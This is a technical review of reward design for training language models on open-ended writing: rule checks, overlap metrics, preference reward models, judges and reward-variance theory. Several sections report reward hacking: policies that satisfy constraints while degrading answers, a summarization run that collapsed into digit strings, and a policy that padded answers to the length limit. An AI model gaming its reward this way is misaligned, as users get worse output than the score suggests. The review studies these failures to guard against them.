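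Training on such checks makes this behaviour more common. Pyatkin and colleagues ran GRPO on ordinary requests with constraints attached, and rewarded each constraint that an answer met. The scores of their instruction-tuned starting model, Tülu 3 8B, rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge assesses answers to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, a loss of more than a third that they describe as slight harm. In their example, a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Many models prioritise the recipe, while models trained on the checks tend to prioritise the constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward model's score to balance the checks.

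Yoon and colleagues measured the trade-off in five setups, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, training on the checks raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100 and lowered response quality from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality fell by 2.05 points on the prompts where the starting model had failed the check and the trained model passed it. GPT-5.6 Sol judged quality, so the quality scores are estimates, but the drop appeared in all five setups.

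Their explanation starts from Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, a constraint *c* and an answer *y*,

$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(c\mid y,x)+\log p(y\mid x)+\text{constant}$$

The first term on the right measures whether the answer meets the constraint, which is all the check tests. The second measures how plausible the answer is as a reply to the request alone. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," scores well on the first term and very badly on the second.

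Rewarding the second term as well, using the starting model's probabilities, taught the policy to repeat phrases, because repeated text is highly predictable. CALIF, the method developed in response, gives a small fixed bonus only when an answer's predictability falls within a range. The starting model's answer to the constrained prompt sets the lower limit, and its answer to the request alone sets the upper limit. An answer more predictable than the upper limit gets no reward at all. With CALIF, average quality held at 4.6, but constraint satisfaction rose to only 34.6, less than half the gain from the checks alone. Because both limits come from the starting model's answers, the bonus protects existing quality but gives the policy little reason to exceed it.

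*IFDECORATOR* (2025) instead uses a separate check that the answer serves the user's intent, along with "trip wires" meant to expose policies that exploit the rules.

### A worked case: summaries of 20 characters

A blog post, *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, describes a run that failed on an even simpler rule. It is one person's demonstration, so it illustrates a mechanism but cannot show how common the failure is. The task was to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters, and the reward for a summary of *n* characters was

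$$r=-\,|20-n|$$

A 20-character summary scores 0, the maximum, and a 100-character one scores −80. The reward doesn't depend on the Reddit post, so the letter "a" typed 20 times would also score 0.

The author trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with eight answers per post, a limit of 256 tokens per answer and a KL weight of 0.001. Within the first 1 per cent of the data, the policy was answering every post with random numbers up to the token limit. Each answer was 256 characters long and scored −236. Because all eight answers to a post now had the same score, the policy stopped improving.

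The post does not explain why a reward for 20 characters led to 256, but the reason may be that the reward counts characters while the limit counts tokens. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so prose that runs to the 256-token limit has about 1,000 characters and scores around −1,000. Qwen's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token, so 256 tokens of digits have only 256 characters and score much better than other answers that run to the limit. An ordinary one-line summary would have scored far better still, but once the policy had stopped sampling such summaries, no update could reinforce them.

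The final score was far below what a plain short sentence would have received, so this was at least as much a training collapse as reward hacking, which is what the post calls it.

The KL penalty was now the only term still acting on the policy, so the optimizer reduced the divergence from the starting model, which had jumped during the collapse, to about 0.05. The reward stayed flat. The policy can still produce nonsense at this low divergence because the experiment used Hugging Face's training software, which reports an average per token. After a long string of digits, even the starting model assigns a high probability to more digits, so most tokens add little to the average. Over 256 tokens, 0.05 still adds up to about 13, which is a large divergence for a whole answer.

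The author suggests a larger model, a better prompt, a lower token limit, a higher KL weight or a judge that penalizes incoherent text. The last two would discourage the digits, but only the judge could distinguish a 20-character summary from other text of that length, and only if it were also given the post.

### Overlap with a reference text

A rule can partly assess content if someone supplies a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the response and the reference, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *L* words, and the two texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual balanced score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*).

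Suppose the reference answer to the woman with the tight chest is "You should see a doctor today". The reply "You should not see a doctor today" contains all six words of the reference in order, so it scores 12/13, or 0.92. "Please get medical help this afternoon" gives the right advice but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

BERTScore matches tokens by similarity, so they no longer have to be identical. A neural network turns each token into a vector that depends on its context, and the program pairs each token with the one in the other text whose vector is most similar. It averages these similarities in both directions. "Medical help" now gets some credit for resembling "a doctor", but the reply with "not" still scores very high because nearly all its tokens have a close match.

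The policy doesn't see the reference during training, so it can't copy it. The easiest way to score well is to write what almost any reference on the topic would contain. Li and colleagues saw this in models trained on the two metrics. When asked to categorize machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, the models tended to give a stock definition of each without categorizing them.

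### Overlap metrics against a small learned scorer

In the same study, Li and colleagues compared the metrics with PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter scorer they had trained on about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5. PrefBERT takes an answer and a reference as input and predicts the answer's rating. They also tested a fourth reward, from GRM-Llama-3B, a reward model that is 20 times larger than PrefBERT and needs no reference. They ran GRPO separately for each reward, with four answers per prompt, on about 29,500 prompts from three sources: ELI5 (questions and answers from a Reddit forum), Alpaca (instructions with answers by an older OpenAI model) and LongForm (instructions that a language model wrote to fit existing documents). The answers in this dataset averaged 185 words.

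GPT-4 then graded answers to the test prompts from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated answers to 150 of the prompts, without seeing which model had written them. These are the results for the 3B model:

| Training | GPT-4's grade | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
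| GRPO with GRM-Llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| SFT on the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

Training on either overlap metric lowered the model's GPT-4 ratings, but human raters scored both trained versions slightly above the starting model, so the harm at this size is uncertain. The 1.5B model's GPT-4 rating fell much further, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and 2.47 with BERTScore, but no humans rated its answers.

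The policy trained with GRM-Llama-3B shows why the human ratings matter. It learned to keep writing until it reached the length limit. GPT-4 graded its answers highest among those from the trained models, but people rated them below the untrained model's answers.

PrefBERT did well with both kinds of grader, though its lead among people is hard to measure. Its published overall rating of 3.36 is only 0.05 above ROUGE-L's. But PrefBERT's ratings on the three separate datasets are all higher, at 3.5 to 3.6, and an average can't be lower than every value in it, so at least one of these figures is wrong. If the separate figures are right, the lead is larger. The policy trained with PrefBERT used structured formatting in 81 per cent of its answers, compared with 29 per cent for the starting model. The raters often found such answers more readable, but the formatting may also have helped them guess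 which model wrote each answer.

*BLEUBERI* (2025) reports a much better result for overlap. Its reward is BLEU, an older metric that counts short word sequences shared with a reference. Across four benchmarks and three starting models, GRPO with BLEU produced models competitive with those trained on reward models, and human evaluators found their quality comparable. The method selects challenging instructions and relies on high-quality references. Many of the references in Li and colleagues' study were casual Reddit answers, and they blame noisy references for their poor SFT result. The difference in reference quality may explain much of the disagreement. But for a request like the story of the bear and the seal, even an excellent reference is only one of many good answers, and a metric that rewards overlap with it penalizes the others.

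### Adding a rule to a quality score

Fixed rules don't measure writing quality, but a quality score alone can favor text that breaks them. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent study of creative writing, gives the example of an advertising slogan that must start with "X" and have at most 15 words. A reward model for writing gives 8.9 to a slogan that follows these rules and 9.0 to one that doesn't, so GRPO would reinforce the wrong one.

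The simplest remedy is to add a point to the reward for obeying. But GRPO normalizes the total reward within each group, so the influence of each part depends on how much it varies within the group. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper about converting music into programs, notes that the part with the highest variance can dominate the advantage, whatever weights the developer intended. For example, a point for obeying outweighs the writing score when a group's writing scores range from 7.0 to 7.2, but it hardly matters when they range from 2 to 9.

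Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that adding rewards also merges different cases. Suppose there are two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, and one answer fails both tests. The normalized advantages are −1 and +1 whether the other answer passes one test or both. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, so the advantages are ±1 if the other answer passes one test and ±2 if it passes both. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch.

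The paper also claims that GDPO recovers a signal when three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. With equal weights it does not, because the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when added, as the raw scores do.

RLMR keeps the writing score and subtracts a penalty δ from every answer that breaks a constraint. The penalty is large enough to put all of these answers below the group's mean:

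$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{n\,r^{\mathrm{vio}}_{\max}+n\gamma-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *k* the number that break a constraint, *r*ᵛⁱᵒ_max the highest score among those *k*, and γ the required distance below the mean. When every answer breaks a constraint, *n* − *k* is zero and no penalty can put them all below the mean, so the program discards the group and samples another prompt.

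The two groups of scores from the earlier GRPO example show how the methods differ. Suppose that the last answer in each group is the best written but breaks a constraint, and that γ is 1. In the first two methods, the rule adds one point to each answer that obeys the constraint.

| Writing scores | Add, then normalize | Normalize separately, then add | RLMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0, 7.1, 7.1, 7.2 | +0.40, +0.66, +0.66, −1.72 | −0.84, +0.58, +0.58, −0.32 | +0.46, +0.63, +0.63, −1.73 |
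| 2, 4, 7, 9 | −1.36, −0.52, +0.73, +1.15 | −0.72, +0.02, +1.13, −0.43 | −1.07, 0, +1.60, −0.53 |

Adding the rewards directly works well in the first group, but in the second it gives the largest advantage to the answer that breaks the rule. Normalizing the rewards separately fixes the second group, but in the first it magnifies differences of a tenth of a point, so an answer that follows the rule gets a lower advantage than the one that breaks it. RLMR gives the answer that breaks the rule a negative advantage in both groups.

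### What the RLMR comparisons show

Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with several rewards. To check constraints, they prompted another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to list them and decide whether the answer met them all, so the check could make mistakes that fixed code would not. WritingBench uses a language model to score writing quality, and ComplexBench tests combinations of instructions.

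| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.14 | 74.78 | 83.36 |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 68.42 | 80.41 |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 83.94 | 82.77 |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.91 | 84.04 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.04 | 86.65 |

The rise on IFEval from 83.36 to 86.65 per cent, featured in the abstract, is measured against the untrained model. The gain over the plain average of the two scores is 2.6 points. RLMR also uses a form of dynamic sampling, which drops groups whose scores are all very high or all very low. Without it, RLMR scored 7.34 in writing and 87.14 on IFEval, so most of its writing lead over the plain average depended on this filter and not on the penalty alone.

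The abstract also reports a 72.75 per cent win rate in comparisons by experts, without naming the opponent. The results section gives different figures. In a human evaluation of 200 prompts, RLMR won 45.5 per cent of comparisons with the model trained on the writing score alone and 33.5 per cent of those with the model trained on the average. The rest were ties or losses. One way to get exactly 72.75 is to add half of the remaining comparisons to the 45.5 per cent, which would be fair only if all of those were ties. The 33.5 per cent is more relevant for judging the penalty, but it is hard to interpret without the share of losses.

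### When the easier reward wins

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, where the second reward often came from a simple rule. In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for staying under 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. Accuracy recovered better with GDPO, and with GRPO it began to decline after about 400 steps.

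For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight of the length reward to three quarters or half hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit, and only a cut to a quarter had a clear effect. Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better. The model's accuracy on AIME problems was 55.4 per cent before training. GDPO lowered it to 53.1 per cent with the ordinary length reward and raised it to 57.7 per cent with the conditional one, though more answers then exceeded the limit.

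Length and format are also easier to learn than good writing, so the same imbalance probably affects open-ended tasks, but Liu and colleagues did not test any. A conditional reward would be harder to build for these tasks, because the condition would have to be a minimum quality score from a reward model or a judge.

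## Reward models learned from preferences, and why complex text is hard to score

No fixed rule measures the quality of a story or a report, so developers often use a reward model, which learns to score text from people's choices between pairs of answers.

### From pairs to a score

Each training example has a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y*_c and a rejected answer *y*_r. For example, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) took 43,827 pairs of short stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to a shared prompt, and treated the story with more upvotes as the chosen answer. The reward model is usually a language model with an added final layer that outputs one number, so papers call it a *scalar* reward model.

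The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}}$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs. Suppose a labeler prefers a story where the bear gets lost over one where nothing goes wrong, but the reward model scores them 1 and 2. The formula gives the labeler's choice a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. Once the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. At 4 and 1, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05, so the pair has little further effect on training.

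Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the formula's result, because it uses only their difference. A score of 7 by itself therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good. GRPO can use such scores because it only compares answers to the same prompt. But a developer who wants to reward brevity only above some minimum quality has to find that minimum another way.

### What a choice leaves out

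A label records which answer the labeler preferred, but not by how much. If 90 of 100 labelers choose the first story, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 60 choose it, the loss is lowest at a difference of about 0.4. The difference reflects how reliably people choose one text over the other. A clumsy title that puts off nine in ten readers can therefore produce a larger difference than an ending that six in ten find very memorable.

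The label also doesn't record why the labeler chose one story over the other. A labeler may reject a story because the seal dies, but the chosen story may also be longer, in the past tense and divided into more paragraphs. Training gives weight to whichever differences best predict choices across the dataset.

Reward scores also hide disagreement among labelers. If half the labelers prefer a comic story and half prefer a sad one, the training loss is lowest when both stories get the same score, as it would be for two identical texts. When a developer reduces three votes to one majority label, a two-to-one split produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

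### Length and formatting

Readers preferred the longer story in 65.25 per cent of the pairs that Fein and colleagues first assembled, so a program could have predicted their choices that often just by counting words. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

Without this correction, a one-billion-parameter reward model trained on 1.03 million pairs usually chose the longer story, and its accuracy on a length-balanced test levelled off at 70 per cent. The same model did better when trained on the corrected pairs, although there were less than a twentieth as many.

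Readers on the forum may have good reason to prefer longer stories, if people who write more also tend to write better. But a policy trained on the score can raise it by making its answers longer without making them better. The policy trained with GRM-Llama-3B learned to write up to the length limit.

Formatting is a similar shortcut. The policy trained with PrefBERT used it, though in that case people often found the result more readable. Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for such traits, which still affect the score after training has reduced many preferences to one number and are easier to produce than better content.

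### Several qualities in one number

A story with a good plot and flat prose can get the same score as one with a weak plot and good prose. The quality that makes one story better than others also varies. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,133 sets of four stories by the quality that most clearly separated the best story from the rest. This was creativity in 26 per cent of the sets, coherence in 23 per cent, fluency in 20 per cent, characterization in 19 per cent and relevance to the prompt in 12 per cent. These shares are approximate because the classification relied on scores from language models.

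Existing reward models handled these qualities unevenly. InternLM2-20B-Reward picked the best of the four stories 41 per cent of the time when relevance was decisive, but only 17 per cent of the time when coherence was, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A policy trained on that score might learn to write stories that follow the prompt but have incoherent plots. Eight of the 13 existing models and judges did best on the sets where fluency was decisive, and a reader can assess fluency from almost any paragraph.

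### Faults that take expertise to find

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted judges with human experts on texts that averaged about 9,250 tokens. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer, about 12,000 tokens long, explained the software's commands at length but covered the orientation in only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human grader gave it 5.87. Another answer, 14,000 tokens long, described the wrong streaming technology. Qwen3-Max did not distinguish it from the right one and scored the answer 8.85, compared with a human score of 5.37.

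These examples involve judges rather than trained reward models, but both answers show how a text can look thorough to any scorer that lacks the relevant knowledge. On clinical reviews, where judges had to compare the medical insight of two texts, their average accuracy was 49.8 per cent, no better than chance.

Length alone doesn't explain the errors. Accuracy generally fell as texts got longer on three of the six datasets, but not on creative writing, where some judges did better on longer pieces.

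### Several good answers

The score *r*(*x*, *y*) depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the reader. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers that differ mainly in how well they suit the person who asked. Human graders gave both the chosen and the rejected answers average scores between 4.3 and 5 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's own criteria, the chosen answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

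The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 75.9 per cent in its best subject area, and a Bradley–Terry model fine-tuned for the task reached 57.5 to 60.9 per cent. The existing models did not see the user's profile in the main test, so they had no direct information about that user's preferences. Ma and colleagues attribute these models' above-chance results to an overlap between personal and general preferences. Some of the accuracy may also come from differences in general quality, because the rejected answers were rated up to 0.67 points lower for helpfulness.

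### Text unlike the training pairs

A policy in training may write text unlike the text its reward model learned from. Fein and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model that agreed with upvotes on 78 per cent of new pairs of human-written Reddit stories. They then used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 paid readers to compare the reward model's top-ranked story with its bottom-ranked one. The readers chose the top-ranked story 57 per cent of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41 per cent.

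The two results aren't directly comparable, because upvotes combine the opinions of many readers, while each choice in the second test came from a single reader. Still, the second test compared the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories, which should have been easy to tell apart if the score had generalized well.

Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models did much worse when the preferred story was written by a human and the others by language models. Their own model, StoryReward, did better on these comparisons, but it may have learned partly to recognize human writing, because in about 30,000 of its roughly 100,000 training pairs the preferred story was a human original and the rejected one was a language model's rewrite.

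### Three benchmarks of writing preference

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li et al., 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark meant to measure taste separately from correctness. Twenty language models wrote responses in 51 categories, from eulogies to slogans. The researchers removed responses with clear errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair of responses qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different. The benchmark has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

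LitBench has 2,480 test pairs of Reddit stories from 2023 onwards, labelled by upvotes. StoryRMB, the 2026 benchmark by Xia and colleagues, tests whether a model can find the best of four stories.

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Scalar reward models (%) | Prompted judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench | 50 | 47–63, mean 53 | 42–69, mean 54 |
| LitBench | 50 | 78 (best, trained on matching pairs) | 58–73 |
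| StoryRMB | 25 | 15–50 | 24–66 |

The 53 per cent average for scalar models on WritingPreferenceBench needs careful interpretation because it covers only four models, and Nvidia built one of them, AceMath, for mathematics. AceMath's English results are identical to those of a much larger model, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, in seven of eight genres, which looks like an error in the published table. The strongest of the four, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6 per cent in English. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would rarely score above 53 per cent, so RM-Mistral-7B had learned something about writing.

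Ying and colleagues also emphasize that scores vary widely between genres. On Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2 per cent and Skywork-Gemma 81.8, but these scores probably represent 2 and 9 correct answers out of only 11 pairs, since nearly every result for that genre is a multiple of one eleventh. The broader genres give better evidence. DeepSeek-R1, used as a prompted judge, scored 62 per cent on English promotional and communication texts and 41 per cent on English fiction.

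On StoryRMB, four of the eight scalar models scored below chance, so training on their scores could push a policy towards stories the benchmark rejects. The comparison may favor prompted judges, because four language models voted on the rankings before people checked them. People ranked the stories only when those models strongly disagreed.

Scalar models do much better after training on enough of the right pairs. The best scalar model on LitBench beat every prompted judge, and the better version of StoryReward reached 75.0 per cent on StoryRMB, compared with 66.3 for GPT-4o, the best judge. In both cases the training data resembled the test data, which a developer can't count on once a policy's writing starts to change. Accuracy on fixed pairs also only partly predicts how well a reward model will train a policy.

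Newer judges have not closed the gap. Chen and colleagues tested eight judge configurations, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, on a sample of WritingPreferenceBench. Average accuracy was 57.7 per cent without written criteria and 57.8 per cent with them. On a different task, checking the final answer of a long chain of reasoning, a reference answer raised average accuracy from 55 to 82 per cent, but creative writing has no suitable reference. The study dates from June 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

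### How far readers agree

If three quarters of readers prefer the first of two stories, even a scorer that always picks the majority's favorite can match no more than 75 per cent of individual choices. Two readers chosen at random will agree less often, in 62.5 per cent of cases (0.75² + 0.25²). With a 60–40 split, these figures fall to 60 and 52 per cent.

Low accuracy can therefore mean that the reward model is poor or that readers' tastes differ. In the test by Fein and colleagues, 41 per cent of choices went to the bottom-ranked story, probably for both reasons. Even Ziegler and colleagues, applying their own criteria, often disagreed with one another about which of four texts was best.

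Benchmark designers remove many of the hardest cases. WritingPreferenceBench excludes pairs on which fewer than two annotators agree, and LitBench excludes pairs with close upvote totals. A GRPO group contains many such close cases, so readers would probably agree less about its answers than about the benchmark pairs.

When readers are evenly split between two styles, a small bias in the sample of labelers determines which style scores higher. Training then makes that style more common for everyone, so the score can rise even though half of the readers prefer the other style.

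### Reward models that write their verdicts

A *generative* reward model keeps a language model's ability to produce text. It usually takes both answers together as input and outputs its verdict as a word or letter, either immediately or after writing an assessment of qualities such as plot, characters and style. A prompted judge works the same way but hasn't been trained specifically to judge.

Ying and colleagues argue that good judgments of writing may require this written reasoning. They report 81.8 per cent accuracy for generative reward models, about 30 points above scalar ones, but that figure is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The three generative models average about 65 per cent across both languages. Another seven-billion-parameter model from the same series scored 56.8 per cent in English. Both models were trained to reason before giving a verdict, so the reasoning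 format can't explain the 25-point difference between them.

Other results suggest that reasoning may help in some cases, but not dependably. Fein and colleagues trained a generative model to answer only "A" or "B", and it did about as well as their best scalar model. When they trained it to reproduce GPT-4.1's reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72 per cent. In tests by Chen and colleagues, turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its accuracy on creative writing from 61.1 to 63.8 per cent but lowered its average over all tasks from 57.6 to 52.5.

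Comparing two answers side by side adds another source of error, because their order can affect the verdict. Chen and colleagues showed prompted judges each pair of creative texts in both orders. Kimi-K2.6 gave contradictory verdicts on 10.6 per cent of the pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62.0 per cent and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7 per cent. A judge that picks the same position both times is right exactly once, so these pairs pull its accuracy towards 50 per cent. If there were no ties, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall accuracy of 58.4 per cent implies about 72 per cent on the pairs where its verdict was stable. Running this judge in both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts would therefore make it more reliable, but would take twice as many judge calls and leave fewer usable verdicts. A scalar reward model doesn't have this problem, because it scores each answer separately.

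### Comparing answers within a group

GRPO needs a number for each answer, but a pairwise reward model only picks the better of two. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the program checks both orders. *Writing-Zero* uses fewer comparisons by picking one answer at random as the reference and comparing each of the others with it. An answer that beats the reference gets +1, and one that loses gets −1.

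Suppose the reference is the third best of eight answers and the reward model ranks them all correctly. The two better answers get +1 and the five worse ones get −1, which GRPO normalizes to advantages of +1.58 and −0.63. If the reference happens to be the best or worst answer, a one-in-four chance, the other seven all get the same score and their advantages are zero.

With this method, scores don't need a consistent scale across prompts, and an extreme score can't dominate the group. But it doesn't help when the responses in a group are close. A nearly even comparison still counts as a full +1 or −1, so an unreliable result has as much influence as a clear one.

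### Rewarding Creativity

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, combined these methods in a full training run. The model had to continue a story, given its earlier plot, character profiles and an outline of what should happen next.

The researchers started with more than 4,000 pairs of continuations, each with a professional screenwriter's choice but no explanation. Gemini-2.5-Pro judged each pair twice, with the order of the continuations swapped, and wrote an assessment and a verdict each time. The researchers kept only the roughly 1,400 pairs where both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice, and used them as SFT examples for a generative reward model.

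The researchers used the other human-labeled pairs in a second stage of training with GRPO, along with pairs on which several language models agreed regardless of which text came first. The reward model wrote several assessments of each pair, and each assessment received a reward of +1 for the right verdict or −1 for the wrong one.

The researchers also adjusted these rewards by the reward model's certainty, measured by its entropy. A correct verdict received 0.5 if the model was confident and 1.5 if it was uncertain, while an incorrect verdict received −1.5 if the model was confident and −1 if it was uncertain. When every verdict in a group is correct, ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal. With these weights, the uncertain verdicts score above the group's mean and the confident ones below it, so the update favors less certain assessments. This can keep entropy from collapsing, but it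 also discourages confidence where the model was right.

On 500 test pairs labeled by screenwriters, the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 were:

| Model size | Bradley–Terry (%) | Generative, SFT only (%) | Generative, SFT and GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.8 | 58.2 | 64.5 |
| 14 billion | 53.2 | 61.8 | 66.7 |
| 32 billion | 54.1 | 63.1 | 68.3 |

Prompted as judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 60.0 per cent and Claude-4-Sonnet 62.0 per cent. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four points, so the largest generative model clearly outscored the Bradley–Terry model, which may be no better than chance.

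A scalar model trained on over 43,000 pairs reached 78 per cent on LitBench, so the large gap doesn't show that such models can't learn to judge stories. A generative model may need fewer examples because it can already discuss a story. The main text describes labels by screenwriters, but an appendix attributes the training preferences for both kinds of reward model to language models such as Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet. If most of the labels came from language models, the Bradley–Terry model's result may be due to the labels as much as to the method.

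The policy was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers had trained further on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. They fine-tuned it on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels (SFT), then trained it with GRPO, using scores from the pairwise method. Human annotators then compared continuations for 300 new prompts.

| Trained policy compared with | Win (%) | Tie (%) | Loss (%) |
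|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after SFT | 72.4 | 10.1 | 17.5 |
| GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward | 66.8 | 12.3 | 20.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |

The comparison with ordinary GRPO changes both the reward model and the entropy weighting. To separate their effects, Li, Lei and colleagues trained another policy with the entropy weighting but the Bradley–Terry reward. The full version won 62.7 per cent of comparisons against that policy and 58.9 per cent against a version with uniform weights. Both changes appear to help, and the better reward model seems to matter slightly more.

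This is encouraging evidence that a reward model can improve a policy even if it disagrees with experts on almost a third of pairs. People judged the results, so the gain doesn't depend on another language model's scores. But the paper calls them only "annotators", so it's unclear whether they were screenwriters, which matters if experts and ordinary readers like different stories. The task was also narrower than writing a whole story from one sentence, because it involved short continuations with a detailed outline.

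### Questions for a long text

For informative texts, a developer can replace the general question of which answer is better with more specific ones. *From General Reward to Targeted Reward* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProxyReward, which scores a long text by how completely and accurately it covers the information needed to answer specific questions. A language model creates the training data from simple prompts, so the method needs no reference texts. The researchers report that ProxyReward improved widely used open models by 20 per cent and worked better than using a general language-model judge as the reward.

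With this kind of score, a question about the molecule's orientation could have revealed the gap in the chemistry answer. The score's value depends on the questions, and whoever writes them needs some of the expertise that the general judge lacked. Like a rubric, it divides one vague judgment into several narrower ones. Questions about facts suit reports better than stories, because a story can include every required event and still be boring.

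## What makes a reward model a good or bad trainer

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs. In Li, Lei and colleagues' study of story continuations, the more accurate reward model produced the better policy. But accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, while training also depends on how far apart the scores are and which answers the policy writes.

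### Accuracy and reward variance

Write *g*(*x*, *y*) for the gold score of an answer, the more trusted measure that training never sees. Razin and colleagues define the accuracy of a reward model *r* on a prompt *x* as the probability that it orders two answers as the gold score does:

$$\mathrm{acc}_x(r)=P\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\mathrm{sign}\big(g(x,y)-g(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

A reward model can be good at comparing two answers from a fixed benchmark but bad at comparing two answers from the policy itself, or the reverse.

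Reward variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers that the policy samples:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

An answer that the policy hardly ever writes therefore contributes little to the variance, unless its score is extreme.

Suppose four versions of the story about the bear and the seal range from dull to excellent. Two reward models score them, and two policies differ in how often they write each one.

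| Story | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Policy A writes it | Policy B writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.10 | 0.10 | 33.3% | 25% |
| Passable | 0.40 | 0.11 | 33.3% | 25% |
| Good | 0.70 | 0.12 | 33.3% | 25% |
| Excellent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1% | 25% |

Both reward models order all six pairs correctly, so both are 100 per cent accurate. For policy A, the variance is about 70 times higher with reward model 1 (0.060) than with reward model 2 (0.0009), because policy A almost never writes the excellent story and reward model 2 barely separates the other three. For policy B, reward model 2 has the higher variance, 0.15 against 0.11.

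### Three theorems about speed

Razin and colleagues study the time *t*_γ that training needs to raise the average score on a prompt by a fixed amount γ. Their first theorem gives a minimum:

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{1/3}}$$

Here π₀ is the starting model, and *C* depends on γ, the KL weight, the maximum answer length and how strongly the parameters affect the model's output. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. For policy A, all else being equal, the minimum time is about four times as long with reward model 2 as with reward model 1.

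The bound applies to both the gold score and the proxy score. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the higher derivatives shrink with it, so the gradient can't grow back quickly.

The theorem establishes that good ranking can't compensate for a lack of separation. It doesn't guarantee fast training when variance is high. The bound is also loose, because *C* shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length. For answers of several hundred tokens, it gives little indication of how long a real run will take.

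The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold score, while another that misorders nearly every pair can raise it quickly. The accurate model ranks all answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The inaccurate one gives a single good answer the top score and all the others low scores, in reverse order. With a thousand possible answers, it orders only 0.2 per cent of pairs correctly. Its training time is at most proportional to 1/π₀(*y*), where π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of writing that good answer, *y*. This bound guarantees quick training only if the starting model already writes *y* now and then.

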